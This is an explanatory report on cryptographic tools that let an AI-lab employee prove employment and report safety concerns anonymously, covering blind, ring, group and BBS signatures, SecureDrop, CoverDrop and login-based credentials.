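AdLeaks would have hidden whistleblowers among the visitors to ordinary websites. Advertisements on those sites would contain a small program that made each visitor's browser encrypt the number zero and send it to AdLeaks. A whistleblower would install a modified browser that instead sent an encrypted piece of her document, which an observer could not distinguish from an encrypted zero.

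This produces an enormous number of worthless messages, so AdLeaks used a form of encryption that lets a server combine messages without reading them. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. The worthless messages are encrypted zeros, so if the server combines a thousand of them with one encrypted piece of a document, the result decrypts to that piece. If two pieces end up in the same combination, AdLeaks loses both. The whistleblower's software therefore encodes the document with enough redundancy to reconstruct it from the pieces that get through.

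*A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* modelled a network of 138 million American internet users, each making 50 transmissions a day. Each person would use about 220 KB of data a day, less than an average web page at the time. Sending a 2 MB document would need about 1,010 transmissions, which would take 21 days. These figures come from calculations and server tests, since the designers never ran a network of that size.

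AdLeaks would have been poorly suited to safety reports because it carried messages in only one direction, so investigators could not ask questions. The whistleblower also had to get the modified browser without anyone noticing. The designers proposed putting the installer on the discs that came with magazines at the time, which would be much harder to arrange today.

### Trusting the server less

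The Freedom of the Press Foundation is working to make sources less dependent on SecureDrop's server. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement design with end-to-end encryption, so only the source and the journalist can read their messages. A newsroom could then rent a server from a cloud company without giving the company access to the messages.

SecureDrop's developers had first tried to use the protocol behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. It requires each person's device to store keys that change as the conversation continues, whereas SecureDrop is meant to leave nothing on a source's computer. The server could store those keys for the source in an encrypted file, but Myers points out that a newspaper's SecureDrop may have only one or two users a day. A new file would show an observer that the newspaper probably had a new source, even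 if nobody could open the file.

In the new protocol, the server sends everyone who contacts it the same number of encrypted clues, for example 500. If a reply is waiting for the analyst, she can decrypt one clue with her passphrase, and her browser uses that clue to fetch the reply. Otherwise, she can't decrypt any of them. The server generates new clues for every request, so a stranger who downloads them each day can't work out how many messages the server holds or when a new one arrives.

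At the end of 2025, the Freedom of the Press Foundation described this protocol as "further out on the horizon". It depends partly on WEBCAT, a separate project that would let a browser check that a website is running the correct code. In July 2026, Berra and colleagues reported that the foundation planned to deploy the protocol, with integration work starting that year.

### Can a reporter avoid trusting anyone?

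All these systems require a source to trust somebody. With CoverDrop, she must trust the newspaper, and with Tor, she must trust that the computers relaying her traffic do not work together to trace her. *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (Agrikola, Couteau and Maier, 2022) examines whether cryptography could remove the need for such trust.

One model assumes a public conversation in which everyone can see who sent each message, as in a company chat channel. One participant wants to hide a secret message in the conversation, and at least one other is chatting innocently, unaware of it. A receiver should be able to extract the secret from the full conversation, but nobody should be able to tell which participant put it there. The participants have no private channels and no trusted helper, but they can use a public string of data that someone has generated honestly beforehand.

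Two numbers measure success. A protocol is ε-correct if the receiver gets the secret with probability at least ε. It is δ-anonymous if no adversary can identify the sender with a probability more than (1 − δ)/2 above guessing. With two suspects, guessing works half the time, so an adversary is right with probability at most

1/2 + (1 − δ)/2 = 1 − δ/2.

The protocol guarantees no anonymity when δ is 0, and the adversary can do no better than toss a coin when δ is 1.

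Agrikola and colleagues proved that no protocol can bring both ε and δ negligibly close to 1. This holds even for a one-bit secret, with any number of innocent participants and any number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of the security level.

The proof works because only the sender's messages help the receiver recover the secret. In the model, innocent messages are random data, so an adversary can replace a suspect's last message with fresh random data and try to extract the secret again. This should make the secret slightly harder to recover if the suspect is the sender, and makes no difference if she is innocent. A protocol could avoid revealing the sender this way only if its last round contributed almost nothing, in which case the adversary can ignore that round and test the one before. At least one round must contribute, because the receiver did get the secret. The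 full proof replaces each suspect's message separately and compares the results.

They also found a partial way around the theorem, using an idealised method of scrambling a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. In a conversation of c rounds, their protocol hides the sender from adversaries whose computing time is well below c². After a thousand rounds, it protects the sender only from adversaries limited to far fewer than a million computing steps, which a modern computer performs almost instantly. Quach, Tyner and Wichs later proved, in *Lower Bounds on Anonymous Whistleblowing* (2023), that such protocols can be secure only against adversaries whose computing power is limited in this way, and that even then their anonymity is weak.

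Agrikola and colleagues call their study purely theoretical. It means that the analyst could not safely hide a disclosure in her team's chat channel by encryption alone. It doesn't show that SecureDrop or CoverDrop is insecure, because both rely on parties that the model excludes.

### What a credential would add

An anonymous credential would let the analyst attach proof of employment to her first SecureDrop message, which would give the journalist a reason to reply without first asking for her name. She would have to present the credential only once, because her codename would link her later messages to the first.

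Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (2026) that the EU Whistleblower Directive requires a system to accept reports only from people entitled to make them. Their proposed design separates enrolment from reporting and gives each entitled person a pseudonym for her reports. CoverDrop's developers are considering a related tool, anonymous tokens that would limit how many messages one person can send, to keep abusive users from flooding journalists.

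A credential would also leave traces that a codename does not. The analyst can memorise seven words, but a digital signature is too long to remember, so she would have to store it. If only a few people at the lab had requested credentials, one found on her phone would incriminate her. The newspaper would also have a new record to protect. An unverified tip could have come from an outsider repeating gossip, whereas a stored proof of employment would show anyone who seized it that the source worked at the lab.

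A proof of employment might not fit easily into CoverDrop, which is designed for short messages. AWARE, a reporting protocol described in *Unseen at the Gate, Opened Only in Council* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), adds about 2.8 KB to a 1 MB report. That much data would fill six CoverDrop messages, which the app would send two at a time over three sessions. Some of the extra data serves other purposes, so a proof of employment alone might be smaller.

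Requesting a credential just before filing a report can also reveal who the reporter is. AWARE avoids this by issuing a preliminary token to every registered user on a fixed schedule. A reporter later proves that she owns one without contacting the server again. At the example lab, all 3,000 staff would receive their tokens on the same day, perhaps months before the analyst had anything to report.

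## How can someone prove they work at a lab without giving a name?

An ordinary digital signature could prove that the analyst works at the example lab, but it would also make her traceable. The lab would sign a statement that the holder is an employee and give her a copy. Each signature would be a unique number. If the lab recorded which number it gave to each employee and the regulator kept the number she presented, they could identify her by comparing records.

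Cryptographers have several ways to solve this problem. The analyst could get the issuer to sign a number it never sees, or she could sign as an unidentified member of a group. She could also carry one signed credential and disguise it differently each time she uses it.

### Blind signatures

The oldest method comes from electronic cash. Chaum's *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983) proposed a way for a bank to sign a digital coin without being able to recognise it when the customer spends it. People usually compare this to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside, and the pressure of the pen copies the signature onto a slip inside that the bank can't see.

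Here is a toy example using RSA, a common signature method. The lab's personnel department publishes two numbers, N = 33 and e = 3, and keeps a third, d = 7, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power 7 and keeping the remainder after division by 33, written "mod 33". Anyone can check the signature by cubing it mod 33, which gives back the original number. The analyst's phone picks 4 as the number for her token.

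1. Her phone picks a random blinding factor, 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies 4 by 8 and sends the result, 32, to the personnel department.
2. The department checks that she is on the staff and signs: 32⁷ mod 33 = 32. (The number comes back unchanged only because the example is so small.)
3. Her phone divides by the blinding factor and gets 16.
4. She later sends the regulator the pair 4 and 16. The regulator cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, so the signature is valid.

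The division in step 3 works because raising to the seventh power undoes cubing mod 33, and only the blinding factor, 2, was cubed. The department computed (4 × 2³)⁷, which equals 4⁷ × 2 mod 33, so dividing by 2 leaves 4⁷, the department's signature on the token, 4.

If the lab obtains the pair 4 and 16 from the regulator, it can't match them to its own record, which shows only that the analyst sent 32. A colleague with the token 5 and the blinding factor 7 would also have sent 32. Any of the 20 whole numbers from 1 to 32 that aren't divisible by 3 or 11 could have been her token, because each has exactly one blinding factor that produces 32. The record fits all of them equally well, so even unlimited computing power would not help the lab match the pair to her.

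Real systems use an N with more than 600 digits. They also hash the token number before signing it, which scrambles it in a way nobody can reverse. Without that step, anyone could pick 16 as a signature, cube it, and claim the department had signed the number 4.

The signature gets its meaning from the key, because the lab would announce that it uses this key only for current employees. The department can't add a statement about the analyst, since it doesn't know what it is signing, so the lab would need another key if she wanted to prove that she belonged to the safety department.

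### One-use tokens and Privacy Pass

The analyst needs a separate blind-signed token for each report if she doesn't want her reports linked. If she sent the same pair, 4 and 16, with two reports, anyone who saw both would know that they came from one person. The regulator would also have to keep a list of used tokens and reject repeats, because a thief could copy a token and attach it to a false report.

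Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous access tokens for websites, works this way. Davidson and colleagues separate the attester, which checks that a person qualifies, from the issuer, which signs the token. At the example lab, the personnel department could be the attester and an outside organisation could be the issuer.

An issuer can trust several attesters, and the website that accepts a token doesn't learn which of them checked the user. If five AI labs vouched for their staff to the same issuer, a token would show only that the sender worked at one of the five. This would enlarge the anonymity set, but a report normally has to say which lab it is about. Sharing an issuer would also let an employee of one lab pose as an insider at another, which the regulator wanted to rule out.

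Wood (2024) specifies one type of token that only someone with the issuer's private key can check, and another that anyone can check with a public key. The regulator would need the public type. With the private type, it would have to either ask the issuer to check each token, which would alert the issuer that a report had arrived, or hold a copy of the private key. If it held the key, it could make tokens itself, so a newspaper or court would have less reason to believe the tokens it presented.

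The regulator's website could also require a fresh token by sending the analyst a random value that the token must include. She would then have to contact the issuer just before reporting, and the timing could expose her. Davidson and colleagues also allow a website to leave this value empty, so she could collect tokens long before reporting.

### Ring signatures

A blind signature requires an issuer willing to sign. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) describes a method that needs no issuer. In the paper's example, a cabinet minister wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades and prove that the story comes from someone in the cabinet.

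The analyst first chooses a "ring" of possible signers that includes herself. Each member must already have a public key for an ordinary signature scheme such as RSA, perhaps for an unrelated purpose. She doesn't need the other members' consent, and they may never find out that she included them.

A public key of this kind defines a calculation that anyone can run forwards but only the key's owner can run backwards. In the toy example, the forward calculation cubes a number, and the backward one raises a number to the secret power 7.

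Suppose that the ring has three members, with the analyst in second place. Her signature must satisfy this equation:

E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v

Here v is a random starting value, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ belong to the three members. ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and applying it again with the same string undoes it. E is an encryption step whose key is a hash of the report, so anyone who has the report can run E in either direction. The calculation forms a ring because it starts at v, takes in each member's value in turn, and has to end at v again.

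1. The analyst hashes her report to get the key for E, and picks v at random.
2. For her two colleagues she picks random numbers x₁ and x₃. She runs their public calculations forwards on these numbers to get y₁ and y₃.
3. She works forwards from v past the first colleague and gets a = E(y₁ ⊕ v). She then works backwards from the v at the end past the third colleague and gets b = E⁻¹(y₃ ⊕ E⁻¹(v)), where E⁻¹ is decryption.
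4. The two ends meet at her own place in the ring. They join up only if y₂ = a ⊕ b, so she now knows the value she needs.
5. She runs her own calculation backwards with her private key to find the x₂ that produces y₂.
6. She sends the report with the three public keys, v, x₁, x₂ and x₃.

The regulator computes the three y values from the x values and checks that the ring closes. A hoaxer could get as far as step 4, but he would then need to run one of the calculations backwards, and he doesn't have any of the private keys that would let him do that.

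The regulator can't tell which x value came from step 5. For a given report and v, any two of the x values can be chosen freely, and the equation determines the third. If each value were one byte long, there would be 256 × 256 = 65,536 solutions. The analyst's procedure is equally likely to produce any of them, and so would either colleague's be. An observer with unlimited computing power and everyone's private keys would still have only a one in three chance of guessing the signer from the signature. The observer also couldn't tell whether two signatures came from the same person.

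#### Choosing the ring

The analyst decides how large the ring should be. Each member adds only one or two multiplications, and Rivest and colleagues considered the method practical for rings of hundreds. But each name also makes the signature longer. With 2,048-bit RSA keys, a signature naming all 3,000 staff would take up about 1.6 MB.

A large ring is useful only if its members are plausible authors. If the analyst quoted the concealed test result and signed with a ring of 120, her employer would still suspect only the five people who had opened the file. If she used a ring of only those five, the regulator would find her report more convincing, but she would also be giving the regulator a list of suspects, four of whom never agreed to take part. If she writes again as the same source, she should use the same ring, because if the rings differ, only people in both could have written both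 reports.

#### Proving authorship and limiting proof

Rivest and colleagues describe two variations. In the first, the analyst generates her colleagues' x values from a secret seed instead of picking them at random. If she ever has to prove in court that she wrote the report, she can reveal the seed. In the second, she uses separate seeds, which could let her clear a colleague who came under suspicion, although this would leave fewer suspects. Keeping a seed is dangerous, since anyone who finds it can identify her.

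The other variation limits who can be convinced by a signature. If a company signs a draft contract with a ring of itself and its business partner, the partner knows who signed it but can't prove this to outsiders, since the partner could have made the signature itself. The analyst could do the same by adding a newspaper's public key to a ring of her team. The journalist would know that the newspaper had not signed the report, so someone on the team must have. Someone who later seized the file could not be sure that it came from an employee. But the newspaper could not publish the signature as proof for its readers.

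#### Publishing staff keys

Few lab employees have a personal signing key that outsiders can connect to their job. A proposal on an internet forum suggested that AI companies publish a list of their employees with a cryptographic key for each, such as one from an Ethereum wallet. Any employee could then raise a concern about unsafe practices and prove they were on the list without giving their name. According to the proposal, it would be impossible to work out who had written the message. The signature would not identify the writer, but the contents of the message still could.

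Another forum user doubted that people would adopt such a system, because keeping keys safe is a nuisance. Most people are used to clicking "forgot password", but a lost private key can't be reset that way. A company would also need a reason to publish its staff list, which would be useful to recruiters and spies.

Employees should generate their own keys on their own devices and give the lab only the public keys. If the lab's IT department generated the keys and kept copies, it could forge reports from its own staff, though it could not use the copies to identify the author of a ring signature. A lab that wanted to discredit the system could send the regulator a few absurd allegations, each with a valid signature.

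### Group signatures

A group signature also shows that some member of a group signed a message, but it lets a manager find out which member. This is called opening the signature. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991.

In a typical scheme, the manager sets up the group and gives each member a signed certificate. When the analyst signs a report, her phone attaches her identity, encrypted so that only the manager can read it. The phone also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted identity belongs to someone with a valid certificate and reveals nothing else. The regulator can check this proof without learning who she is. If a dispute arises, the manager decrypts the identity.

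Opening would discourage employees from making malicious reports and give someone falsely accused a way to find the accuser. It might also make a lab more willing to take part.

Rivest and colleagues rejected group signatures for their cabinet minister because the prime minister might control the group's manager, who can identify signers. At the example lab, the natural manager is the personnel department, which would make the scheme useless against the analyst's most likely opponent. An outside manager would be better, but a court could order it to open a signature, and a thief could steal its key and expose everyone who had ever signed a report. The designers can split the key so that several parties, such as a regulator, a judge and a staff representative, must all cooperate to open a signature. This makes abuse harder, but the analyst still has to trust that the three will not agree to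 identify her, perhaps years later and under a different government.

She would be anonymous to the regulator, but the managers could learn her name, so she would have only confidentiality with them.

### Multi-use credentials

Damodaram and Jayasri (2009), in *Authentication without Identification Using Anonymous Credential System*, credit Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya with the first practical credential that a person could show repeatedly without returning to the issuer or letting anyone link the uses. Earlier practical schemes required a new signature from the issuer for each unlinkable use. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also made opening, which reveals the user's identity, an option for particular transactions.

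Their system was based on RSA. Much of the recent standards work concerns BBS, an elliptic-curve scheme that Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham described in 2004 as part of a group signature. BBS credentials don't need a manager who can open them. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Research Task Force, sets out the current version.

#### Signing the attributes

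The analyst's credential contains four attributes: her name (m₁), her department (m₂), her team (m₃) and her employment at the lab (m₄). The scheme hashes each into a very large number.

BBS works with points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and multiplied by ordinary numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but finding the number from the result would take today's computers an impossibly long time. The issuer has a secret number, SK, and a public key W, which is a fixed point BP₂ multiplied by SK. To sign the credential, it computes

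B = P₁ + Q₁·domain + H₁·m₁ + H₂·m₂ + H₃·m₃ + H₄·m₄

A = B · 1/(SK + e)

P₁, Q₁ and H₁ to H₄ are fixed, public points. The "domain" is a number that ties the signature to the issuer's public key and to a header, a piece of text that the holder must always reveal. The issuer calculates e by hashing its secret key, SK, with the attributes and the domain. The signature is the pair (A, e), which is 80 bytes long regardless of the number of attributes. Nobody can compute A for a new set of attributes without knowing SK.

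#### Randomising the signature

The pair (A, e) is unique to the analyst, so she must not show it to anyone. Each time she presents the credential, her phone picks two new random numbers, r₁ and r₂, and computes three points:

D = B · r₂

Abar = A · (r₁ · r₂)

Bbar = D · r₁ − Abar · e

If the signature is genuine, Bbar always equals Abar multiplied by SK. The regulator doesn't know SK, but it can confirm this with a pairing, a function h that takes two points and lets anyone compare such multiplications. It checks that

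h(Abar, W) = h(Bbar, BP₂).

The two random numbers make Abar and D equally likely to be any point in the scheme's group, and Bbar depends only on Abar and SK. All 3,000 employees' credentials would therefore be equally likely to produce any given values of these three points. The lab could not tell from the points whose credential was used, even though it issued the credentials and knows SK.

#### Proving the rest

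The three points are not enough by themselves, because anyone who had seen an earlier presentation could multiply its points by new random numbers and pass them off as a new one. The analyst must also prove that she knows the numbers behind them and that the attribute she discloses is part of the signed credential. If she reveals only m₄, her employment, she proves that she knows hidden numbers that satisfy two equations:

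Bbar = D·r₁ − Abar·e

P₁ + Q₁·domain + H₄·m₄ = D·(1/r₂) − H₁·m₁ − H₂·m₂ − H₃·m₃

The regulator can calculate the left side of each equation. It knows the points on the right side but not the numbers that multiply them, which include her name, department and team.

Her phone proves this by masking. It picks a random mask for each hidden number and uses the masks to compute some further points. It then hashes those points, along with the disclosed attribute and other details, to get a number called the challenge. For each hidden attribute, it sends the regulator

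response = mask + hidden number × challenge.

The regulator puts the responses into the equations and checks that they balance. Someone who didn't know the hidden numbers could pass only by guessing the challenge before choosing the masks, which is practically impossible.

Suppose the hidden number is 7, the mask is 20 and the challenge is 3. The response is 20 + 3 × 7 = 41, and the regulator can't work out the 7 because it doesn't know the mask. If a phone with a bad random number generator used the same mask again with a challenge of 5, the response would be 20 + 5 × 7 = 55. The responses differ by 14 and the challenges by 2, so the hidden number must be 14 ÷ 2 = 7. That number stands for the analyst's name, and her employer could then hash every name on the staff list until one matched. Looker and colleagues therefore require new, unpredictable random numbers for every presentation.

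The analyst can also include her report in the challenge, through a field called the presentation header. The proof then works as a signature on the report, and nobody can attach it to a different report. If the regulator supplies a random value for the same field, nobody can replay an old proof either.

A presentation with three hidden attributes is 368 bytes, which would fit in one of CoverDrop's 512-byte messages but leave little room for anything else.

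#### What a presentation still reveals

Selective disclosure lets the analyst show her department to one recipient and only that she works at the lab to another. She could also use a set membership proof to show that her department is either safety or research without revealing which, and a range proof to show that she has worked at the lab for more than two years without giving her start date.

Every presentation still reveals some information. The regulator sees the header and the issuer's public key, and can work out how many attributes the credential contains and the positions of those she disclosed. An issuer can use any of these to tell holders apart. For example, if the lab's header gave an expiry date one year after each person joined, every presentation would reveal the holder's joining date. Looker and colleagues require issuers to use the same header for a large number of people.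 They also recommend padding all credentials to the same number of attributes and keeping the attributes in the same order.

The analyst could check that the issuer has followed these rules by comparing her header and issuer key with those of a few colleagues, but asking for them shortly before a leak could raise suspicion. A public list that everyone's software checked automatically would be safer.

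### Could a future computer identify her?

A regulator may keep a report for decades, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer built in that time could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

A computer powerful enough to break BBS could calculate the issuer's secret key and forge credentials, but it could not find out who had made an earlier presentation. Looker and colleagues call this everlasting privacy. The data in a presentation could have come from any eligible holder, so more computing power would not reveal which one made it. The RSA versions of blind and ring signatures also have this property. Typical group signatures do not, because they contain the signer's identity in encrypted form, and anyone who broke the encryption could identify the signer of every old signature.

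The protection covers only the presentation of the credential. The credential stored on the analyst's phone is an ordinary signature on her name and team, and would identify her to anyone who found it. Someone could also record her encrypted internet traffic today and decrypt it once quantum computers are available. Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025) reported that about half of the encrypted web connections to the company's network were already protected against this. The analyst would need to know whether her connection to the reporting channel had the same protection.

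If a quantum computer broke the issuer's key, its operator could forge proofs of employment. Recipients could then trust a proof only if they could show that it was made before the break. Cloudflare notes that the ability to forge credentials might attract a hostile state.

Credentials can be built to resist forgery by quantum computers, but they are large. In 2023, Cloudflare built an experimental version of Privacy Pass from a modified form of the signature standard ML-DSA and a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof, both believed to resist quantum attack. With balanced settings, it produced a 112 kB proof in 660 milliseconds. The fastest settings produced a 173 kB proof in 300 milliseconds, and settings that took 4.8 seconds cut that size nearly in half.

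Cloudflare considers this too slow for its purpose, limiting how many requests each visitor can make to a website, but a reporter who sends a few messages a year could easily wait five seconds. The size would be no obstacle on SecureDrop, but 112 kB would fill about 219 CoverDrop messages. Cloudflare also examined credentials designed specifically around lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, and found them still unfit for real-world use.

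### Comparing the four methods

The table assumes that the software works correctly and that every holder has the same kind of credential. "Collusion" means that the issuer or manager compares records with the verifier.

| Method | Who must cooperate | Repeated use | Unlinkable despite collusion? | Can anyone open it? | Does anonymity survive a later break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind signature | Issuer, for every token | New token each time | Yes | No | Yes |
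| Ring signature (RSA version) | Nobody, but colleagues need public keys | Unlimited | Yes, as there is no issuer | Only the signer, if she kept a seed | Yes, unless she used a seed |
| Group signature | Manager, to set up the group | Unlimited | No, if the manager can open signatures | Yes, the manager | Usually not |
| BBS credential | Issuer, once | Unlimited | Yes | No | Yes, for presentations |

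BBS looks like the best fit if the lab is willing to issue credentials or an outside issuer can confirm who works there. The analyst would collect her credential when she joined, as all employees would, and would not need to contact the issuer again before reporting. A ring signature would suit staff at a lab that refused to cooperate, if enough of them had public keys. Blind-signed tokens are the simplest to build and would be adequate for occasional reports if the lab gave all staff a supply on a schedule.

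### Standards in 2025 and 2026

Privacy Pass is the most mature of these systems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published its architecture and issuance protocols in June 2024. In October 2025, Cloudflare described two designs for credentials that a person can use more than once. An IETF working group had adopted one, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, while the other, Anonymous Credit Tokens, was still an individual proposal. Both require the verifier to hold the issuer's private key. That is reasonable when one company both issues and verifies the credentials, but it makes the designs a poor choice for an independent regulator.

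BBS signatures can be checked with a public key, but their specification was still a draft in January 2026, and extensions to it were still drafts that June. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) describes how an issuer can sign attributes it cannot see, so a credential could contain a secret known only to its holder. Another draft by Kalos and Bernstein lets a verifier recognise a returning holder where an application needs this. Bormann (2026) proposes a credential format that can tie a credential to a key on one device. This would make it harder for an employee to lend or sell her credential to an outsider, but she would have to use that device herself.

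Governments are also introducing digital identity documents, but these may not let a lab employee prove her job without being traced. The European Union planned to launch a digital identity wallet in 2026. According to Cloudflare, the proposed design gives each attestation fixed elements, such as a public key and a signature, that colluding recipients could compare to track a person. The planners' main remedy was to make attestations expire quickly, which they acknowledged was only a partial solution. Cryptographers recommended anonymous credentials instead. One obstacle was that the EU's catalogue of approved cryptography then listed only established methods such as RSA.

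### The people who could have made the same proof

Each of these methods hides the analyst only among the people who could have produced the same proof. For a blind-signed token, those are the people who received tokens under the same key, and for a ring or group signature, the members of the ring or group. For BBS, they are the holders whose credentials match everything she disclosed, including the header.

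If she reveals only that she works at the example lab, she could be any of 3,000 people, provided that all of them hold credentials. If only 40 employees had signed up for one, she would be one of 40. Naming her team would cut the set to 12, and combining attributes that look harmless can narrow it further. For example, 300 people at the lab might work in its London office and 400 might have joined in 2024, but only one member of the evaluations team might fit both descriptions. A proof that revealed her team, office and start year would then identify her, even if it was perfectly zero-knowledge.

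## Who can issue the credential when the employer must not know?

The obvious issuer is the example lab's personnel department, which is part of the organisation the analyst is hiding from. The lab could refuse to issue credentials, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel but not to help staff prove to outsiders that they work there. If it did issue them, it could record who collected one and when, and it could tamper with them so that a valid proof reveals who made it.

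### Checking that everyone has the same key

The lab could tamper most easily by signing the analyst's credential with a key it uses for nobody else. Her proof would still hide her name, but the regulator has to check it against the matching public key, and the lab would know whose key that was. An IETF draft describes a person with her own key as having "an anonymity set of size one".

The lab wouldn't need 3,000 keys to do this. If it already suspected the five people who had opened the test result, it could give each of them a special key when their credentials came up for renewal and leave everyone else's credentials alone.

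*Key Consistency and Discovery* (Davidson, Finkel and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways for people to check that they have all received the same key. It assumes that the organisation behind the key is malicious, so the analyst's phone can't rely on getting the key directly from the lab, which could give each employee a different one. The phone could instead download a shared copy of the key from another organisation, such as a newspaper or a support group. Everyone who uses that copy gets the same key unless its keeper is working with the lab, and comparing copies from several organisations makes such collusion harder. The phone could also download the key from the lab again over Tor. The lab would not know who was requesting it, so it would not know when to send the special key.

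Another option is a public log where the lab can add keys but never remove them, like the Certificate Transparency logs for website certificates. This works only if somebody checks the log. According to the survey, most software that could check a website certificate's log receipt before accepting the certificate doesn't do so.

Even a public list of keys doesn't protect employees if it can be any length. As another IETF draft points out, an issuer could list a different key for every person. All 3,000 employees at the example lab would see the same list, but each would have a different key on it.

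The list therefore has to be short, but the lab must replace its key from time to time in case someone has stolen it. The IETF's Privacy Pass architecture describes this as a trade-off between privacy and security, because each replacement starts a new group of holders. If only new employees got credentials under the new key, someone who joined in March would be hidden only among people who joined at about the same time. To avoid this, the lab should reissue everyone's credentials whenever it changes the key.

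A simpler check is possible because a lab would issue credentials to few people. The regulator could publish the one key it accepts from the lab, and the analyst's phone could test her credential against it before she sent anything. If the lab had given her a different key, the test would fail. The regulator would probably have to build this check itself. The draft survey expired in January 2024, and the IETF's *Checking Resource Consistency with HTTP Mirrors* (2024), which specified one of the checks, expired that August.

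### Giving everyone a credential

If every employee got a credential on their first day, the lab's record of who collected one would be harmless, because it would just be a copy of the staff list.

Staff would have a reason to keep the credential if it had everyday uses. Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems* describes a demonstration in which an employee of an imaginary company proves her employment to an online health clinic to claim a workplace benefit. The clinic learns where she works but not who she is, and her employer doesn't find out that she used the clinic. She could use the same credential to support a safety report.

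Crescent turns ordinary signed documents into anonymous credentials. It accepts login tokens, which are short signed statements about a user that many workplace systems already produce. The employer doesn't have to change its systems or know about Crescent (Paquin, Policharla and Zaverucha, *Crescent*, 2024), so a lab could become an issuer without agreeing to it.

The analyst's device proves in zero knowledge that it holds a token validly signed by the employer, that the token has not expired, and that it contains the facts she wants to disclose. The software expresses these checks as about 1.6 million small equations, roughly a million of which come from hashing the token. The proof shows that she knows numbers that satisfy all the equations.

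For a 2 KB token, the first stage took 27 seconds on a laptop, but the user does it only once per credential. Each later proof took 22 milliseconds. Crescent randomises the stored proof each time to stop anyone linking two uses. The verifier multiplies two of the stored values, so the software can, roughly speaking, divide one by a random number and multiply the other by it without changing the product, just as 6 × 4 and 3 × 8 both make 24. The resulting proof is 987 bytes long, which would fill two CoverDrop messages.

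Recipients have to trust whoever generated Crescent's public parameters, because someone who kept the secret numbers used to generate them could forge proofs. Ordinary tokens are easy to copy, so a website that received an employee's login token could use it to pose as her. Crescent also works with credentials locked inside a phone's secure hardware, which would prevent this copying.

*zk-X509* (2026) applies a similar idea to X.509, a common type of digital certificate, so that people can register blockchain wallets without revealing their identity. If a lab gives its staff certificates for connecting to its network, they might be able to use those the same way.

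### Signing in with Google

StealthNote is a website where people post messages as anonymous members of their organisation. It relies on a login token signed by Google instead of the employer, so it works for organisations that use Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for companies. The pseudonymous blogger mempirate (2025) describes the method, which would work like this at the example lab:

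1. The analyst's browser creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. She signs in to Google with her work account. The browser puts the public key in a field called the nonce, which websites normally fill with a random value to stop anyone from reusing an old login.
3. Google returns a signed token that contains her work address and the nonce.
4. Her browser makes a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed a token with an address at the lab's domain and with this public key in the nonce. The proof hides the part of the address before the @ sign.
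5. She signs her message with the private key and posts it with the proof.

According to *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025), the token stays on the employee's device. The website's server checks the proof, confirms that it uses Google's real public key, and stores it where other users can check it too. The server never receives her name, though it could see her network address unless she used Tor.

Baldimtsi, Lindstrøm and colleagues (2024) use the same trick in *zkLogin* to authorise cryptocurrency payments. They point out that revealing only the domain of an email address effectively produces a ring signature. At the example lab, the ring would be everyone with a work account, and none of them would need to publish a key.

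Producing a zkLogin signature takes about three seconds, but the researchers found that generating such a large proof could crash a browser or cause long delays, so they let users have a server generate it. The server can't sign for the user, but it would see her token, so a reporter should generate the proof on her own device.

Google also sees the nonce. If it contained the public key in plain form, Google could find the same key attached to a message on StealthNote and look up who had logged in with it. A login system audited by OpenZeppelin, a security company, avoids this by mixing a secret random number into the nonce. The analyst would need to know that her tool did the same. This would matter especially to a Google DeepMind employee, because Google both employs her and signs her token.

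The proof shows only that the sender has an account at the lab's domain. Contractors often have one, and if the lab shares its domain with a parent company, so does everyone at that company. Former staff can't use this method once the lab has closed their accounts.

#### What the employer can see

An employer can probably see which of its staff signed in to StealthNote. According to *Access Evaluation log events*, a Google guide for company administrators, Google makes a log entry when it issues an access token, which lets an app request data about the user. The entry includes the employee's email address and network address, the app's name and the time. An app can appear in the log even if it requests only basic sign-in information, as in Google's sample entry.

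StealthNote logins may not appear in the log. StealthNote needs only an identity token, which is the signed statement about the user, and the guide doesn't explain whether the log includes logins that produce an identity token but no access token. The analyst should assume that it does.

Administrators can use a second log to review which employees use which outside apps, filter the results by department, and set up alerts, according to Google's *OAuth log events*. Security companies also sell tools that monitor these records. Elastic's *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* is a ready-made rule that runs every ten minutes and flags an employee's first sign-in to an unfamiliar app. It is meant to catch hackers who have taken over an account, but it would also flag the analyst.

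These logs can make the anonymity set much smaller, even though they don't show what she posted. If 30 of the example lab's 3,000 staff had signed in to StealthNote, her message must have come from one of those 30. If she was the only one of them who had opened the test result, the lab could identify her without examining the proof.

*ExPrESSO* (2025) presents a login system in which the identity provider doesn't learn which site the user is entering. The site proves in zero knowledge that it is one of the provider's registered sites, and the provider then signs the token. This would keep StealthNote's name out of the log, but Google would have to adopt the system first.

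### Sending yourself a grocery list

In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built prototypes for Psst that avoid a suspicious login. One uses DKIM, a signature that a company's mail server attaches to outgoing email so the recipient's provider can detect spam and forgeries.

Trapp explains that the tool generates a random grocery list. The analyst emails the list from her work account to her personal account, downloads the message and uploads it to the tool. The server checks the signature and the list, then gives her a credential showing that she has an address at the lab. The list has to be random because otherwise anyone who had received an email from a lab employee could upload that email and pose as the sender.

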